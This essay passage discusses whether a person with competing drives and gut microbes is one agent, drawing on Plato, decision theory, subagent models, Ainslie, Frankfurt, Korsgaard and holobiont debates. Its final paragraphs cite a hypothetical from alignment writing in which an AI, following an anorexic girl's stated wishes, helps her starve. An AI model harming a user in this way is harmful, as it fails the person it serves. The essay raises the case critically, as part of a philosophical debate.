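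In *Free Agents* (2023), Kevin Mitchell, the neurogeneticist who co-wrote the critique of autism microbiome research, argues that evolution made living things into causes in their own right. Their nervous systems use information about the body and the world to keep them alive, and patterns of brain activity have the effects they do because of what they mean to the animal. He also thinks physics leaves the future partly open and neurons are noisy, so the lowest-level details do not fully determine what an animal will do. If so, the second principle in the exclusion argument is false. On this view, ghrelin informs the sandwich buyer's decision, but the whole person makes it and can weigh hunger against the meeting and the drive.

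The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches the opposite conclusion in *Determined* (2023). He argues that a person's actions come from their biology and surroundings, from that morning's hormones back to their childhood and genes, none of which they chose. He adds that random noise in neurons would not make an action any more the person's own. One of his examples, the study of hungry judges, is weak support.

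Sapolsky is right about noise, but Mitchell's claim about meaning does not depend on noise. Suppose the buyer's whole history made it certain that at one o'clock they would want lunch and believe the café was open. It would then be hard to say whether they deserve credit or blame for what they did. But if they would have gone somewhere else on learning that the café was closed, their belief still affected where they went.

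## Is a person with competing drives and resident microbes one agent?

When we explain why someone went to lunch by citing their hunger and their belief that the café was open, we assume that both belong to one agent. Inner conflict makes this assumption somewhat harder to defend. That person may want to leave for lunch but also want to stay because of a promise to a colleague, and a hunger striker may want food while refusing it. Plato concluded from a similar case that a person has several parts.

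### The thirsty man who refuses to drink

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates begins with the principle that one thing cannot do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. A man who stands still while waving his hands has one part at rest and another moving, so he is not an exception. Likewise, an archer pushes the bow away with one hand while pulling it closer with the other.

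Plato argues that wanting something and refusing it are opposites, and that a thirsty person, in so far as they are thirsty, wants only to drink. Yet thirsty people sometimes refuse a drink, so something other than their thirst must hold them back. Plato says this restraint comes from reasoning, and he separates a rational part of the soul from an appetitive part that hungers, thirsts and lusts.

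The argument depends on thirst being a desire simply for drink, not for good drink. If people thirsted only for good drink, someone who learned that the water was foul might lose their thirst for it, and we would not need a second part to explain why they refused it.

Plato adds a third part, spirit, using a story about a man called Leontius. Leontius wanted to look at the bodies of some executed men but was disgusted by the wish. He covered his head, then ran up to the corpses and cursed his own eyes. Plato argues that anger is not just another appetite, because Leontius was angry at his own desire. He argues that it is not reason either, because small children get angry before they can reason.

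According to *Plato and Tripartition of Soul*, Socrates asks whether each part of the soul can lead a person to act by itself. Scholars disagree about how clever the parts are. *Agency in Plato's Republic* argues that even the appetitive part can work out how to get what it wants and has some idea of its own good, which would make it a subagent.

The refusal to drink is weaker evidence for parts of the soul than Plato thought. A person might want seawater because it is wet and refuse it because it is salty. These are different respects, so his principle allows a single agent to do both. The argument also seems to produce too many parts. Someone in bed who wants both breakfast and sleep is drawn towards getting up and away from it. Both desires are appetites, so by the same reasoning appetite itself would have to divide.

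### What consistency requires

Modern decision theory allows for inner conflict, as long as a person's preferences fit together well enough for one set of goals to explain their choices. Above all, the preferences must not run in a circle. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink they started with.

Changes in appetite do not break this rule. A hungry person prefers a sandwich to none, and a full person may prefer the reverse. These preferences can be consistent because eating one when hungry and eating one when full are different outcomes. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for reward is consistent in this way, because the formula stays the same while the value of a meal changes with the state of the animal's body.

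Suppose a hungry person with a new book pays £1 to swap it for a voucher for next week's lunch. After eating, they pay £1 to swap the voucher back for the book. They now have the same book and £2 less. Today's hunger does not justify the first swap in the same way, because it doesn't affect how hungry they will be next week, when they would use the voucher. Doing this every working day would cost them £10 a week.

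One could still make these preferences look consistent by describing the outcomes in more detail, perhaps as "a voucher while hungry today" and "a book while full today". This would be a fair description if the person enjoyed looking forward to lunch and thought an hour of that was worth the money. But if any difference in circumstances could count as a different outcome, no choices would ever be inconsistent. The consistency requirement can rule out choices only if outcomes are distinguished by differences the person cares about.

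### Choosing next week's snack

Hunger affects people's choices about a later meal. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered a week later, with a choice of apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. The researchers visited either just after lunch, when most people would be full, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. They told people at which of these times the snack would come. When they returned, they let everyone choose again.

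The table shows how many people chose chocolate, crisps or nuts, which a separate group had rated as the unhealthy options. The last column is calculated from the numbers of people who changed their minds.

| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Unhealthy choice in advance | Unhealthy choice on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
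| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |

People did think ahead, as those who were full chose more unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be hungry than for a time when they would be full. But present hunger mattered too. Among people choosing a snack for just after lunch the following week, 44% of those who were hungry when they chose wanted something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who were full. Being hungry at five o'clock is poor evidence of how hungry someone will be after lunch next week, so present hunger seems to have affected the choice without being a good reason for it.

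Participants did not rate their hunger, and they may also have been more tired late in the afternoon, which could have made chocolate more appealing. Each person chose in advance only once, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would pay to swap back and forth. Still, if people's choices for next week depend on whether they have just had lunch, a trader could in principle charge them for a swap in each direction.

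### A committee with vetoes

A person can also lack a single ranking of their options without losing money. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes someone who will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that they do not rank every pair of options. If they were indifferent between the pizzas, they would be willing to swap when it cost nothing.

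A committee of two would choose in the same way if each member had a veto. Suppose one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. If they start with a plain cheese pizza, the committee will accept either topping and then the other. But it will never swap one topping for the other, because that would make one member worse off. It also cannot end up paying for a series of trades that leads back to the pizza it started with, because both members would then have the same pizza and less money.

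Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences aren't circular, though some require more than two members. The committee's final choice can depend on which offer came first, as people's choices often seem to. Wentworth suggests that human behaviour is roughly what a committee of subagents would produce.

In the voucher example, the model suggests that the person loses £2 because competing wants take turns controlling the choice, with the want for lunch prevailing at noon and the want for reading at two. Having several wants would not by itself cause the loss. If a subagent for lunch and a subagent for reading each had a permanent veto, the person would keep the book and both pounds. The governors in *The Mind in the Wheel*, which get more votes as their errors grow, could produce the same costly reversals.

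A permanent veto does not fit people very well, however. The prisoners in the Maze began their fast although it would make them hungry, so hunger had no veto over that decision. People regularly frustrate one want to satisfy another, as when they get out of a warm bed to go to work.

### Why the committee might become one agent

Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that subagents with vetoes can miss chances to all benefit, which gives them a reason to merge.

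In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the two share a pizza. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, Wentworth refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, Lorell refuses. They could therefore end up with mushroom, although both like pepperoni better than mushroom and could have reached pepperoni in two swaps.

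To avoid this, they can make a contract before any offers arrive. Wentworth promises to let anchovy replace mushroom, and Lorell promises to let pepperoni replace anchovy. One of them could lose if one kind of offer is much more common than the other, so they use a lottery to decide whether each promise takes effect. They set the odds so that they expect to have anchovy as often as before. Overall, they get less mushroom and more pepperoni, which suits them both. If both promises take effect, the pair ranks all the toppings in a single order, as one agent would.

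Wentworth and Lorell list some weaknesses in their argument. If the subagents disagree about which offers are likely, they might not find a contract that both would accept. The subagents also look ahead when they make the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd.

Sami Petersen uses this second point in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid choosing a plan it considers worse than another available plan. To do so, it has to look ahead and rule out such plans. If the pair knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow the anchovy, they could accept the anchovy as a step towards the pepperoni, without a contract. Petersen also describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it still doesn't prefer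 hay to water.

A unified agent probably does not need to rank all its options. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in nursing can still pick one and pursue it sensibly.

Whether subagents can all gain from merging may also depend on how many outcomes are possible. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* proves that, in a mathematical model where agents combine their preferred probabilities for different outcomes, all of them can be strictly better off if there are three or more possible outcomes, but not if there are only two. If drives resemble the agents in this model, a hungry person's drives have less room for compromise when the choice is between eating and fasting than when there are several meals to choose from.

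### Bargaining with a later self

Courts can enforce a contract between two people but not an agreement between one person's drives. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie offers an account of how people keep agreements with themselves. The parties to these agreements are mostly the same person at different times.

The Amsterdam experiment contains the kind of conflict Ainslie describes. About half the volunteers chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead, but 83% took one on the day. The increase occurred even when people were hungry both times, so a change in hunger cannot fully explain it. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is, but they would rather leave the effort of resisting it to their future selves.

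Read and van Leeuwen attribute the reversal to the extra weight people give to the present. Suppose an apple is worth 25 when the person eats it and 200 in later benefits, while chocolate is worth 100 at each stage. Anything in the future counts for half. On the day, the apple is worth 25 + 100 = 125 and the chocolate 100 + 50 = 150, so the person takes the chocolate. A week earlier, both stages were in the future, so the apple was worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100, and the person planned to have the apple.

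Ainslie's solution is to treat today's choice as a precedent. If the person takes the chocolate today, they have reason to expect they will take it next week too. If today's choice also settles the next three weeks, then with the same numbers, four apples are worth 125 + (3 × 112.5) = 462.5 and four chocolate bars are worth 150 + (3 × 100) = 450. The apples are now worth more, although the person still values the present as much as before.

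This works only while the person believes that one lapse will lead to others. A birthday is a convenient exception, and a person who finds a new exception every week no longer has a rule. In the Amsterdam results, the groups that had planned more healthy snacks also ate slightly more of them, so plans may have some effect. With 50 people in each group, though, those differences could be due to chance.

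### Does hunger have a goal of its own?

Describing drives as vetoing or bargaining makes them sound like small people. A part of the mind should count as an agent only if it has its own goal and can find new ways to pursue it when the usual way fails.

Hunger meets this standard only in part. AgRP neurons can make a mouse seek food, and they respond to an empty feeder as well as to the state of the mouse's body. But if the sandwich buyer finds the café closed, getting lunch elsewhere requires remembering the vending machine, checking their pocket for change and judging how long they can be away. They would use the same knowledge if they wanted a coffee or a quiet place to make a phone call. It is therefore more natural to say that the person pursues lunch because they are hungry than that the hunger itself pursues lunch.

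Some of the volunteers in Minnesota ate in secret, which took planning and deceit. Those skills belonged to the volunteers, who could also have used them for other purposes, such as avoiding a lecture. The secret eating therefore doesn't show that hunger had become a separate agent inside them.

Wentworth constructs the committee from the pattern of preferences, so his argument shows that a committee could make the same choices, but not that the brain contains one. The selves in Ainslie's account are better candidates for agents, since each can remember, plan and act. However, they are stages in one person's life, not parts that exist side by side, so they give little support to the idea that hunger is an agent.

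### Unity as something a person achieves

Consistency alone does not make a choice a person's own. A man who gives up his job, home and friends for alcohol may have very consistent preferences and never pay for a series of trades that leaves him with what he started with. He may still wish he could stop drinking.

People have desires about their desires, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made these central to his account of the will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). One of his examples is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to take it, and who wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt holds that when this addict takes the drug, a force other than his own will moves him, even though the desire is in his own head. Another addict has the same craving but does not care which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and thinks he lacks something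 essential to being a person.

Some patients on GLP-1 drugs have reported feeling that losing their urge to eat left them freer to do what they wanted. On Frankfurt's account, the drug weakened a desire they had not endorsed. Someone who loves food and takes the drug only because a doctor insists might describe the same change as a loss.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If a person can be at odds with their craving, they can also be at odds with their wish to be rid of it, and a third desire would not obviously settle the matter. Frankfurt later answered that what counts is wholehearted commitment, meaning the person has no remaining doubt about which desire they want to act on. That avoids an endless series of further desires, but people can be wholehearted for bad reasons. Someone with anorexia may fully endorse a refusal to eat that comes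 from the illness.

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that people become unified by acting on principles. A person has one body and has to do one thing at a time, so when their desires conflict, they must decide which to act on. In deciding, they treat some principle as their own, and over a lifetime these decisions make them a particular person.

Korsgaard takes the idea from Plato, whose argument for dividing the soul is only half of his account. She rejects the view that reason and appetite fight until one overpowers the other, because it doesn't explain why the result should count as the person's action. A city's decision differs from one neighbourhood's victory over another because it follows rules that belong to the whole city. Plato likewise says that reason should rule because it can plan on behalf of the whole soul, and he calls people temperate when all three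 parts of the soul agree that it should rule.

Korsgaard's account makes unity a matter of degree, which seems right, but it explains lapses less well. If a volunteer in Minnesota broke the diet he had chosen to follow, Korsgaard would say that his action was defective and less fully his own. Yet he walked to the shop, bought the food and might well apologise for it, which suggests that he saw the action as his own. Perhaps, to be one agent, a person needs only enough unity to notice such a conflict and take responsibility for resolving it.

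### Are the microbes part of the agent?

A person's drives belong to their own body, but under the manipulation hypothesis, some influences on appetite may serve bacteria rather than the person. If people and their microbes form a single individual, however, those influences would not come from outside.

In *A Symbiotic View of Life* (2012), Scott Gilbert, Jan Sapp and Alfred Tauber argued that animals have never been individuals in the traditional sense, because they depend on microbes to develop, digest food and fight disease. Biologists call an animal together with all its microbes a holobiont. On this view, gut bacteria are part of the person.

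Ellen Clarke, a philosopher of biology, likens gut microbes to a ship's rats and fleas. *The Post-Human Body* argues that defining a person's body by usefulness includes both too little and too much. Many gut microbes do nothing for their host, and some cause harm, so the definition would include only some of the holobiont (the host and its microbes). It would also exclude the appendix if the appendix is not essential. But it would include plants, which people need for oxygen, and sexual partners, whom they need for reproduction, though nobody thinks either is part of a person's body.

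Clarke prefers to ask whether an organism and its partner share an evolutionary future. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside human cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. People inherit them from their mothers, so mitochondria that harmed their host would usually reduce their own chances of being passed on. Some human genes came from viruses and now also pass from parent to child. Most gut bacteria arrive from the surroundings, can leave for another host and have evolutionary interests that may conflict with the person's. Clarke therefore counts mitochondria as parts of the body and gut bacteria as partners.

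Angela Douglas and John Werren made a related criticism in *Holes in the Hologenome* (2016). For natural selection to treat a host and its microbes as one unit, the same partners would have to stay together reliably from one generation to the next. Some do, but many do not, and even within one gut some microbes help the host while others harm it. Douglas and Werren think a host and its microbes are more like an ecological community than a single organism. This fits Johnson's argument that manipulation is difficult because hundreds of competing strains are unlikely to act together.

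In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a typical 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells, a ratio close to one to one. The bacteria weigh only about 200 grams in total. People often cite a ratio of ten to one to support the idea that humans are mostly microbe, and Clarke repeats that figure, though the argument does not depend on it. Counting cells is a poor way to find out who made a decision, because most human cells are red blood cells, which take no part in decisions.

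A microbe could influence a choice without being part of the agent that makes it. Clarke notes that chocolate affects mood too, and that if everything that affected mood were part of the body, "then my body is mostly chocolate". If a bacterial molecule made the sandwich buyer stop eating a few bites early, it would help to explain the leftover crust. But the bacteria did not know about the café or weigh lunch against the meeting. Even if the manipulation hypothesis were true of some strain, that strain would be more like an outside influence on the agent than a part of it.

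The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks the body's interests deserve more attention in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. He argues that the body has its own goals, such as keeping blood sugar within a safe range, which people often cannot report. An AI that followed only the stated wishes of a girl with anorexia might help her starve while her body was showing signs of danger. Miller extends the argument to the microbiome because human health depends on it.

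The example is a good reason for an AI system to monitor the body, but a weaker reason to treat the body as having values of its own. We would want the system to protect the girl's heart because her life depends on it, not because the heart has a claim against her. Miller accepts that the wishes of a dying patient who wants to stop treatment may outweigh the body's efforts to survive. We can't tell from blood pressure and blood sugar when they do. Someone has to judge what would be good for the patient, usually by asking the patient first.
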